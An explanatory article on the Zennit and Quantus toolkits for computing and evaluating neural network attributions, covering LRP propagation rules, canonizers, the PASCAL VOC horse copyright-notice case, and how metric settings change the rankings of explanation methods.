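# Zennit and Quantus: Sebastian Lapuschkin's work on software for computing and testing neural network explanations

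## What the two toolkits are for and who built them

Zennit and Quantus are open-source software packages for working with explanations of neural networks, the layered programs that learn from examples to sort images, text and other data. Zennit computes the explanations and Quantus tests how good they are. Both come from researchers in Berlin, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI) or the Technical University (TU Berlin). Sebastian Lapuschkin of Fraunhofer HHI co-authored both. The packages belong to explainable AI (XAI), a field that exists because a trained network is a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights, and reading them doesn't show why the network classified a particular photograph as a horse.

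### Attributions, heatmaps and relevance

These explanations are attributions. An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. In a photograph, the features are the pixels. A score is positive if the pixel counted towards the predicted class and negative if the pixel counted against it. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the photograph.

An attribution describes a single prediction, not the model as a whole. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a ship-detecting network for which the wheelhouse matters most in one picture and the sails or the bow in another. They also call attributions a reduced form of explanation. Nobody has a complete explanation, which would trace the whole causal chain from input to output.

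There are many ways to compute the scores. Zennit centres on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The network first processes the image in the normal way and produces a score for some class, say "horse". LRP treats that score as a quantity to share out and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides the relevance it holds among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If a neuron holds a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. A neuron that fed several others adds up what comes back from each of them:

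$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to it, and $R_i$ is the relevance that neuron $i$ ends up with. Since every neuron hands on exactly what it received, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the score that the network gave:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

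This property, called conservation, means that a pixel's relevance can be read as its share of the prediction. Scores from the older technique of sensitivity analysis can't be read this way, because they use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, rather than how much the pixel contributed to the output. The formula above has several variants, called propagation rules, and some of them lose part of the total relevance to make the computation more numerically stable.

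### The horse and the copyright notice

The group's best-known result concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, December 2015) reported the result first, and the 2019 paper made it famous.

The group compared a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics over small patches of the image and passes them to a simple linear classifier. On horses, the two had similar average precision, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model, but their LRP heatmaps had almost nothing in common. The network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was on a small copyright notice in the bottom left corner.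 The researchers then checked the data and found such notices on about a fifth of the horse pictures. They reported that the flaw had been in a heavily used benchmark for almost a decade.

They then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. When they cut the notice out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse. These tests used chosen images, so they do not give a rate for the whole class. The average heatmap over many horse pictures is also hot in that corner, which is evidence that the Fisher vector model generally relied on the notice.

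Part of the reason is the design of the Fisher vector model, which divides each image into fixed areas and describes each area separately, so a mark that always appears in the same place is an easy cue. The network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses and started with better features.

Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with it. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them.

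Someone had to look at heatmaps one at a time to find the notice, which does not scale. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for a whole class and groups similar ones into clusters, so a person only has to inspect a few examples from each. SpRAy found four ways the Fisher vector model recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by the notice in upright pictures, by the notice in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other riding equipment. It also revealed a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed sound until then. The group had padded the edges of aeroplane pictures to make them square, and the network had learned to use the plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

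*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit together with CoRelAy, which runs analyses such as SpRAy over a dataset's attributions, and ViRelAy, a web application for browsing the results. The paper recreates the 2019 analysis with these tools and plots each picture's attribution as a point on a plane, with similar attributions close together. The birds formed one even cloud, while the horses formed a main cloud with several small clusters off to the side. In each of those clusters, the pictures carried a slightly different version of the copyright notice, and the relevance fell on that notice.

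Anders and colleagues point out that this was a demonstration with a known answer. They ran a harder check on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each class, they trained models to tell it from one other class, some on clean data and some on data where half of the pictures in one class had a tiny grey box in the top left corner. At test time, they put the box on the other class instead. The models trained with the box did consistently worse, so they had learned to use it. The clusters were a less reliable sign. A score for how cleanly they separate rose considerably for the tampered models in some settings, but not in all. An outlying cluster is a good reason to look at the pictures, but a model without one may still rely on something like the box.

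### From the LRP Toolbox to Quantus

Zennit is the third LRP package with Lapuschkin's name on it. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, released the method for Caffe, a deep-learning framework. They also included simple Matlab and Python versions for experimenting, which ran networks through the toolbox's own interfaces rather than a common deep-learning framework. Caffe reached end of life in 2018, and nobody actively maintains the toolbox now. The second package, iNNvestigate, put LRP and eight other methods behind one interface. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues presented it in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018), and the journal version followed in 2019. It worked only with models built in Keras, a library that ran on Google's TensorFlow, and adding new propagation rules took a lot of work. Users of PyTorch, the other big framework,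 had Captum, which has a wide range of attribution methods but, according to Anders and colleagues, only one LRP rule and no way to give different layers different rules. Zennit gave PyTorch users more LRP rules and a way to assign them by layer. Its preprint appeared in June 2021 and the journal version, in *PLOS ONE*, in January 2026.

Zennit has no metrics for scoring the quality of an attribution, but Quantus does. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) released the paper *Quantus* as a preprint in February 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it the following January. They counted two metrics in Captum, two in IBM's AIX360, one in TorchRay, and 27 in their own package, sorted into six groups. They listed iNNvestigate among the libraries with none, which is slightly unfair because Alber and colleagues had built one into it.

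Christopher Anders is the first author of the Zennit paper and Lapuschkin the last, after David Neumann, Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller. Anna Hedström is the first author of the Quantus paper. Lapuschkin is seventh of its eight authors and one of three corresponding authors, with Hedström and Marina Höhne, whose lab at TU Berlin hosts the code. LRP is harder to trace to him because he was first author of the 2015 paper under his birth name, Sebastian Bach. He is listed as Bach on the preprint of *Analyzing Classifiers* and as Lapuschkin on the 2016 conference version. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a look back at ten years of this research, credits LRP to a team under Müller and Samek and calls it the first method to explain neural networks' decisions systematically. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as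 systematic, since the 2015 and 2016 papers cite earlier work on sensitivity maps and deconvolution.

### The case for measuring explanations

The Berlin researchers hold that showing an explanation is not enough and that somebody has to measure whether it is right. They argue this in jointly written papers, so it is fairer to call it the group's view than Lapuschkin's. His own public emphasis is a little different. In *XAI as a Tool Beyond Model Understanding*, a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, Lapuschkin (2024) announced a route "From Heatmaps to Concepts and XAI Automation". On its unsigned page *Research Topics*, Fraunhofer HHI likewise promises to use XAI "beyond mere visualization". Both phrases are about doing more with explanations, which is a reason to want them to be correct, but neither is a call for metrics. The quotations in the institute's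 retrospective are Samek's.

Hedström and colleagues make the fullest case for metrics. They start from the problem that a classifier's output can be checked against labels, but there is usually no known correct explanation to compare an attribution with, nor an agreed definition of one. Samek and others have built a controlled test bed in which the correct explanation is known, as BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, reports in *Benchmarking neural network explanations*. The test bed helps in comparing methods in general, but it doesn't provide correct explanations for someone's own network, such as one trained on hospital scans.

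The obvious substitute is to judge by eye whether a heatmap makes sense, but Hedström and colleagues call people "questionable judges of quality". The horse case shows why. Anyone asked to pick the better of the two heatmaps would have chosen the one that highlighted the horse, yet the one that highlighted the corner accurately showed what its model was doing. A strange heatmap can come from a bad model or a bad attribution method, and a sensible-looking one can come from a method that finds outlines in any picture whatever the model does. Looking at the heatmap isn't enough to tell these cases apart. In 2015, cutting out the notice changed the prediction, which settled the matter.

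Hedström and colleagues also say that XAI papers commonly base their conclusions on "one-sided, sometimes methodologically questionable evaluation procedures". Without a standard procedure, they say, each team devises its own test, with its own settings and preprocessing, and the results can contradict one another. They don't count such papers or accuse anyone of picking a test because it makes a method look good, but readers can't rule this out when researchers are free to choose the test.

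The group had been measuring the quality of explanations long before Quantus. The first LRP paper included a test called pixel-flipping, which changes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and records how fast the model's output falls. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to regions of larger photographs and described quantifying a heatmap's quality as an open problem. Bach and colleagues also used this kind of test to choose the LRP variant for the horse heatmaps. They scored several variants for the Fisher vector model and kept the one that did best, although it broke the conservation principle.

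By 2019, LRP users commonly applied different rules to different layers. In *Towards best practice in explaining neural network decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), with Lapuschkin as last author, admitted that this practice rested on "humanly observed evidence alone", meaning that the heatmaps had looked better. Their measurements supported the practice, but nobody could have known beforehand that the visual judgement was right.

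Hedström and colleagues call visual inspection of explanations an important complement to quantitative metrics. They also concede that the metrics are "far from fault-proof", because no single metric suits every task and changing a metric's settings can change which explanation method scores best.

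## Computing attributions with Zennit

Computing an attribution with LRP involves several choices. In Zennit, the user picks propagation rules, assigns them to layers with a composite, rewrites parts of the network that are awkward for LRP with canonizers, and starts the computation with an attributor. The current release on PyPI, the Python package index, is Zennit 1.0.0.

### Choosing a propagation rule

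Propagation rules differ in how they split a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with values 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and no bias (a constant that many neurons add to their weighted sum). The inputs contribute 2 and −1, so the neuron's output is 1. Let its relevance also be 1.

The simplest rule, LRP-0, is the formula from the previous section with the contributions written out:

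$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight and $b_j$ is the bias. The two inputs get relevance scores of 2 and −1. LRP-0 stays closest to what the network computed, but its scores can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 2 and −1.9, the denominator would be 0.1 and the inputs would get scores of 20 and −19. Anders and colleagues point out that LRP-0 is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and that gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

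LRP-epsilon adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With an epsilon of 0.25, the inputs receive relevances of 1.6 and −0.8, and 0.2 of the total is lost. In the near-cancelling case, they receive about 5.7 and −5.4 instead of 20 and −19. The rule therefore damps weak and contradictory contributions but loses some relevance. Zennit's default epsilon is one millionth, which prevents division by zero but does little else, so damping requires a larger value.

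LRP-gamma strengthens the positive weights. In the formula, $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and likewise for $b^+$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+} R_j$$

A gamma of 1 doubles the positive weight, so the contributions become 4 and −1 and the inputs get (1.33, −0.33). The rule favours evidence for the class but keeps some of the evidence against it. As gamma grows, the result approaches that of the z-plus rule, which ignores negative weights altogether:

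$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

Now the inputs get (1, 0). The scores are very stable, but the second input, which halved the neuron's output, looks irrelevant.

Z-plus is also a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions, weighted by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The total relevance stays the same if $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Anders and colleagues print the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and suggest $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, but their formula subtracts the $\beta$ part, so those values would triple the relevance. The software's defaults, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, are correct.

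Biases can also absorb relevance. If the example neuron had a bias of 1, LRP-0 would give its inputs (1, −0.5), and half of the relevance would go to the bias instead of the pixels. Zennit has an option that sets biases to zero while it computes relevance.

### From gradients to relevance

PyTorch computes the gradients needed for training by recording every operation during the forward pass, then working backwards through the record. Zennit reuses this mechanism. A PyTorch network consists of modules, such as layers and activation functions, and programmers can attach functions called hooks that run whenever data or gradients pass through a module.

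Zennit's hooks insert a step that leaves the data unchanged just before each module. During the backward pass, a hook at the module's output stores the values arriving from the later layer. When the pass reaches the inserted step, a hook there applies the propagation rule to the stored values and overwrites the gradient with the result, so the earlier layer receives relevance instead of a gradient. At the end, the relevance of every pixel is stored where PyTorch normally puts the image's gradient.

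The user supplies the relevance at the output. The examples in Zennit's *Getting started* use 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, so the pixel scores are fractions of the prediction. To make the pixel scores add up to the network's score for that class, the user has to supply that score instead of 1.

The most common problems arise because hooks attach only to modules. If a programmer writes an addition as a plain plus sign, or calls an activation function as an ordinary Python function, PyTorch sends the ordinary gradient through that operation. The same happens at any module for which the composite has no rule. The program still finishes and produces a heatmap, so the mistake is easy to miss. One quick check is to add up the pixel scores and see whether the total is far from the starting relevance.

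### Assigning rules to layers

A composite assigns rules to modules by their type, name or position. Zennit's examples often use EpsilonGammaBox, a composite that suits image classifiers such as VGG-16. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by three dense layers, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer.

EpsilonGammaBox uses LRP-epsilon in the dense layers. With the default epsilon this is practically LRP-0, so the scores stay close to the computation that led to the decision. In the convolutional layers it uses LRP-gamma with a gamma of 0.25. A feature in these layers usually covers a patch of the picture rather than a single pixel. According to Anders and colleagues, the gamma rule spreads relevance over the whole feature, which makes the heatmap easier to read.

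The first convolutional layer works directly on pixels and gets the box rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)} R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the pixel's value, $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values it could have, and $w^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Under LRP-0, epsilon or gamma, a pixel with the value 0, such as a black pixel in an unscaled photograph, gets no relevance because its contribution is 0 whatever its weight. The box rule instead measures a pixel's value from the lowest possible value if its weight is positive and from the highest if its weight is negative.

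Users have to supply these bounds in the same units as the network's input. Programmers often rescale pictures so that pixel values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, in which case bounds of 0 and 1 are wrong. Zennit's examples use −3 and 3.

Among the remaining modules, activation functions pass relevance on unchanged. Average pooling, which shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring values, divides relevance in proportion to those values. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, and its ordinary gradient goes only to that value. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* treats this as the right behaviour for LRP. Users can override parts of a ready-made composite by putting their own assignments in front of it, because Zennit uses the first match.

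Early LRP users applied one rule to every layer, which produced what Anders and colleagues call subpar explanations. The one-neuron example suggests why. LRP-0 can produce extremely large relevance values wherever contributions cancel, and a deep network has many such places. Z-plus in every layer could never show evidence against a class. A large epsilon loses relevance at each layer. If all 16 layers of VGG-16 lost a fifth, as the example neuron did, only about 3% would reach the pixels.

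### Rewriting the network with canonizers

LRP can assign different attributions to two networks that compute exactly the same function if their layers are arranged differently. Canonizers deal with this problem by temporarily putting the network into a standard form.

The usual case is batch normalisation, a step that often follows a convolution. In a trained network it subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $g$ and adds a learned shift $s$. All of these operations are linear, so the convolution and the normalisation are really one linear layer in two pieces. A canonizer merges them by giving the convolution new weights and a new bias:

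$$w' = \frac{g}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} \, w, \qquad b' = \frac{g}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} \, (b - \mu) + s$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After the merge, the normalisation step does nothing and the network's output is unchanged. The code note *fusing batchnorm and conv* implements the merge and compares the result with the original pair of layers on the start of a ResNet-18.

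The ready-made composites have no rule for batch normalisation, so without the canonizer, relevance passes back through it by the ordinary gradient. Suppose the normalisation triples the example neuron's output and shifts nothing. The gradient then triples the relevance, and under LRP-0 the inputs get (6, −3). If the canonizer first merges the normalisation into the neuron's weights, they become 3 and −3, and the inputs get the correct relevances, (2, −1).

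In ResNets, another widely used family of image classifiers, each block adds its input to its output. The standard code does this with a plain addition, so there is no module for a hook. The gradient of a sum is 1 for both terms, so both branches receive the full relevance and the total doubles. ResNet-50 has 16 of these additions, so the total would grow by a factor of 65,536 if the other rules conserved relevance perfectly. Zennit's ResNet canonizer replaces each addition with a Sum module, and a rule then divides the relevance in proportion to what each branch contributed.

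Canonizers can go wrong too. The one that merges batch normalisation identifies neighbouring layers by the order in which the programmer assigned them to the network. According to Zennit's reference page, this only works correctly if data pass through the layers in the same order. The canonizer also can't detect an activation function that isn't a module, so it may merge two layers that have one in between, which changes the network's output. Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* warns that the attribution then belongs to the modified function, not the original one. Comparing the output with and without the canonizer would reveal the error. The model also shouldn't be saved while a canonizer is active, since the file would contain the altered weights.

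These are practical problems for anyone who uses recent networks. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, a paper with Lapuschkin as last author, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023) say that methods of this type often run into difficulties on modern architectures. Anders and colleagues cite other work that found that canonizers measurably improve attributions.

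### Running the attributor

The attributor applies the canonizers, attaches the rules, runs the network forwards and backwards, and then removes the canonizers and rules. The basic attributor, Gradient, returns LRP scores if the user gives it a composite and plain gradients if not.

Zennit also implements SmoothGrad and Occlusion. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of a picture and averages their gradients. With a composite, it averages their LRP scores instead. Occlusion covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes. It uses no gradients, so a composite has no effect on it.

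### Other libraries

Anders and colleagues compare Zennit with several other packages and conclude that only Zennit and iNNvestigate can assign different rules to different layers, and that only Zennit has canonizers. Their description of Captum as a library with a single LRP rule for all layers doesn't match its current documentation. According to Captum's *LRP* page, users can set a rule for any layer, and layers without one get a default for their type. Captum also has more than one rule, since FoXAI, another explanation library, imports both an epsilon and a gamma rule from it.

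| Library | Framework | LRP rules | Different rules by layer | Canonizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch | All common rules, custom rules | Yes, with ready-made composites | Yes |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | Common rules | Yes, but hard to customise | No |
| Captum | PyTorch | Epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta with 1 and 0 | Yes, set on each layer | None on its LRP page |
| TorchRay | PyTorch | Z-plus, as Excitation Backprop | No | No |

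Anders and colleagues say that TorchRay doesn't support LRP, but they list Excitation Backprop among its methods and note elsewhere that this method is equivalent to LRP's z-plus rule. Nobody has maintained TorchRay since October 2019.

Zennit still has the advantage of ready-made composites and canonizers, which save users much work. Rules with the same name can also differ between libraries. A user on GitHub reported that Captum's alpha-beta rule removes negative weights, whereas the published formula removes negative contributions. The two are equivalent when all inputs are positive. But a negative input with a negative weight makes a positive contribution, which Captum's version would leave out.

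### Transformers

Zennit is much less complete for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their central operation, attention, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, while the rules above assume that inputs are multiplied by fixed weights. Zennit has no built-in rule for attention, and its model-specific canonizers cover only VGG and ResNet. Transformers also typically use layer normalisation, which calculates its mean and standard deviation separately for each input and so cannot be merged into fixed weights in advance. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, which documents a package for the Julia programming language, includes a separate rule for layer normalisation.

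Zennit users can write such rules themselves. The developers advise trying a new composite first, then a canonizer, and a new rule only if neither is enough. The Berlin group's LRP code for transformers is in a separate library, LRP-eXplains-Transformers (LXT), which is the more natural place to start for a language model. The package tdhook contains rules adapted from both LXT and Zennit.

### Analysing a whole dataset

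CoRelAy runs SpRAy, the cluster analysis from the previous section, on the attributions that Zennit has computed. It can shrink the heatmaps first to save computation, and then it links each attribution to its most similar neighbours, which produces a graph. In the matrix $A$, an entry is 1 if two attributions are linked and 0 if not, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links that each attribution has. CoRelAy then computes the eigenvalues of

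$$L = D - A$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a clear jump. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the attributions into groups, and t-SNE arranges them on a plane. CoRelAy can store intermediate results, so the user can try another number of clusters without starting again.

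ViRelAy shows the plane in a web browser, with a colour for each cluster. When the user selects some points, the matching pictures appear below, with or without their heatmaps. The user still has to decide whether a cluster reveals a flaw.

The CIFAR-10 check from the previous section tested this procedure on models that had learned to use a planted grey box of 2 by 2 pixels. Anders and colleagues set up ten two-class tasks, pairing each class with the one before it. For each task, they trained five models with the box and five without. They computed the attributions with EpsilonGammaBox. The cluster score that rose in only some of the tasks, called the "tau score", measures how easily a straight boundary separates the clusters.

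The researchers call the tau score a weak indicator, and it may be weaker in practice than their experiment suggests. They could compare every flawed model with a clean one trained on the same task, but someone inspecting a hospital's model has only that model and can't tell what its score would have been without the flaw.

### Research that uses Zennit

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends Zennit's code. An LRP heatmap may show that a striped area mattered but not whether the network treated it as fur, fabric or something else. CRP also identifies the concepts the network used, where they are in the picture, and which parts of the network encode them. In a Fraunhofer HHI press release (2023), Lapuschkin called it "the next step in AI explainability" and said the group was looking forward to applying it to large language models. Other researchers have used Zennit for clinical gait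 analysis and for choosing which neurons to freeze so that a network doesn't forget an old task while it learns a new one.

Before Zennit, a PyTorch user who wanted to repeat an LRP result often had to reimplement the rules from the formulas, and small differences in how the code handled biases or negative inputs could change the heatmap. With Zennit, different teams can run the same implementation. The developers test every change automatically on several versions of Python and aim for the tests to cover every line and branch of the code. Other packages also use Zennit, including PnPXAI, which builds its LRP methods on it.

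Repeating a result requires more than the name of the composite. A paper that mentions only EpsilonGammaBox leaves out the pixel bounds, the canonizers and the treatment of biases, and changing any of these can change the scores.

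## Scoring attributions with Quantus

Quantus can score attributions from any library and has built-in support for Captum, tf-explain and Zennit. The user supplies a trained model, a batch of inputs, their labels and an attribution for each input, and picks a metric. Most metrics return one number per input, which the user can average. Localisation metrics also need a mask that marks where the object is. Robustness metrics also need the function that computes attributions, because they recompute them for slightly altered inputs. Quantus can run several metrics on several attribution methods in one call.

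### Six groups of metrics

Hedström and colleagues counted five metrics in other libraries: three for faithfulness, one for robustness and one for localisation. Their table left out libraries without any metrics, such as Zennit. Quantus also covered complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties. It has grown from 27 metrics to 37 in the current version, 0.6.0.

| Group | Example | Good score | Metrics in 2023 | Metrics now |
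|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: do high-ranking features drive the output? | Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of features and correlates their total score with the change in output | High | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness: do similar inputs get similar attributions? | Max-Sensitivity finds the largest change in the attribution after small changes to the input | Low | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation: are the high scores on the object? | Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is on the object | High | 6 | 7 |
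| Complexity: does the attribution use few features? | Complexity computes the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features hold most of the total | Low | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation: does the attribution change when parts of the model or task become random? | The parameter randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones | High (a large change) | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic: does the attribution obey a stated rule? | Completeness checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and for a reference input | High (it passes) | 3 | 3 |

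The rules for whether a high or low value is good have exceptions. Sparseness is a complexity metric, but a high value is good because it means a few features hold most of the score. The Random Logit Test, a randomisation metric, compares the attribution for the correct class with that for a random other class. If the user measures their similarity, a low value is good.

A demonstration notebook from Quantus compares four attribution methods on 17 ImageNet pictures and ranks them incorrectly on two measures. On the Random Logit Test, Saliency, which uses plain gradients as scores, has the highest similarity, 0.81, and the notebook ranks it first. But a high similarity means that the attribution hardly depends on the class. The code also drops minus signs before ranking, so Integrated Gradients comes first for faithfulness even though its stored score of −0.08 is the worst of the four.

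A score can also be misleading when it is read in the right direction. Localisation metrics assume that the model relies on the object. The heatmap that exposed the copyright notice in the horse pictures would score badly on them, even though it was correct. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn about this.

### Pixel-flipping step by step

Pixel-flipping starts by ranking the features by their attribution scores. It replaces the highest-ranked feature with the replacement value, runs the model again and records the output. Then it replaces the next feature as well, and continues until none of the original input is left. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly, because the features that matter most go first. A simple way to score the curve is to add up the outputs:

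$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{d} f\left(x^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements. A lower total is better. For photographs, users normally replace many pixels at once to save time. In Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*, each step replaces 224 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image takes 224 steps instead of 50,176.

A model with two features is enough to show how much the replacement value matters. Let the model be $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input (0.6, 1.0), so the output is 2.8. Attribution A gives the features scores of (1.8, 1.0), and attribution B gives them (0.3, 0.5). Both come from Integrated Gradients, which measures how far each feature is from a reference input and multiplies that distance by the average gradient between the two. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and reference values $r_i$, this is simply

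$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

A uses 0 as the reference for both features, and B uses 0.5. A's scores add up to 2.8, the difference between the outputs for the input and for (0, 0). B's scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the input and for (0.5, 0.5). Both therefore pass the completeness test, each relative to its own reference. LRP-0 would give the same scores as A.

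A ranks $x_1$ first and B ranks $x_2$ first, so pixel-flipping removes the features in opposite orders:

| Replacement value | Attribution | Output at the start | After one replacement | After two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 0 | B | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | A | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | B | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

A ranks above B when the replacement value is 0, but the ranking flips at 0.4 and B ranks higher at 0.5, although the model, the input and the attributions stay the same.

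The reason is that replacing feature $i$ with a value $v$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - v)$, which is the Integrated Gradients formula with $v$ as the reference. On a linear model, pixel-flipping therefore gives the better score to the version of Integrated Gradients whose reference is the test's replacement value. If the features are pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, a reference of 0 measures how much the output depends on a pixel not being black, and a reference of 0.5 measures how much it depends on the pixel not being mid-grey. Neither is the right measure in general, but a researcher who reports only one of the tests has in effect chosen which version scores better.

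### How settings change the ranking in real networks

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They used Deletion, a version of pixel-flipping that scores the area under the curve, to rank more than a dozen attribution methods on ImageNet pictures. They repeated the test with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including zero, the mean, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking depended heavily on the replacement for both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

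They also give two proofs for linear models. With a replacement value of 0, the best order is by weight times input, as in attribution A. When the test instead adds noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, they conclude that Saliency, which orders features by weight alone, does best, but the sign is wrong. In the example above, adding the average noise of 0.5 to $x_1$ first raises the output to 4.3, while adding it to $x_2$ first raises it only to 3.3, so ordering by weight gets the worse score. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends on what the test puts in place of a feature.

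Picard and colleagues found that the usual candidates for a neutral replacement involve a trade-off. Some remove information well but produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because something important is missing. Others keep the picture natural but leave information in it. For example, if a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills the gaps realistically will replace the snow with more snow, and the output won't fall.

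The reverse test, Insertion, starts with a picture made only of replacement values and puts the highest-ranked pixels back first. Its rankings were more stable on the ResNet50, but about 80% of the score came from pictures unlike the training data, so the stability isn't very reassuring. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each model that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise than the usual replacements, but it adds an optimisation step that may not find the best image.

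Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied how far a researcher could exploit the choice of settings. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by running the model on many partly masked copies of the input. When they replaced pixels with uniform noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Saliency scored best at 20.2 (lower is better), ahead of KernelSHAP at 23.9 and LRP at 25.2. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP moved from last to first at 19.3, ahead of Saliency at 23.0 and KernelSHAP at 24.9.

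They then searched 18 combinations of settings for the ones that most favoured a chosen method. These combined three step sizes, three replacements and whether or not to normalise the scores, all based on common practice. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On 100 ImageNet pictures, Saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, but they could shrink its lead over KernelSHAP from 3.8 points to less than half a point. So the settings don't always decide the winner, but readers can't tell from a single result whether they did.

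Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. Across their four datasets, the average rank was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for Saliency, where 0 is best. The ranks varied so much between settings that the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. This approach makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

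The Quantus notebook also includes a sensitivity analysis that scores the four methods with Faithfulness Correlation under 12 combinations of settings. Every method ranks in every position at least once, and Saliency comes first five times and last four times. Some of this variation is probably chance. Each score is an average over 17 pictures, with only ten random sets of pixels for each picture. An attribution unrelated to the model would typically score about 0.08 away from zero, and the first few scores in the notebook are between −0.06 and 0.12. Separating the effect of the settings from noise would require far more random sets.

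### What Quantus leaves to the user

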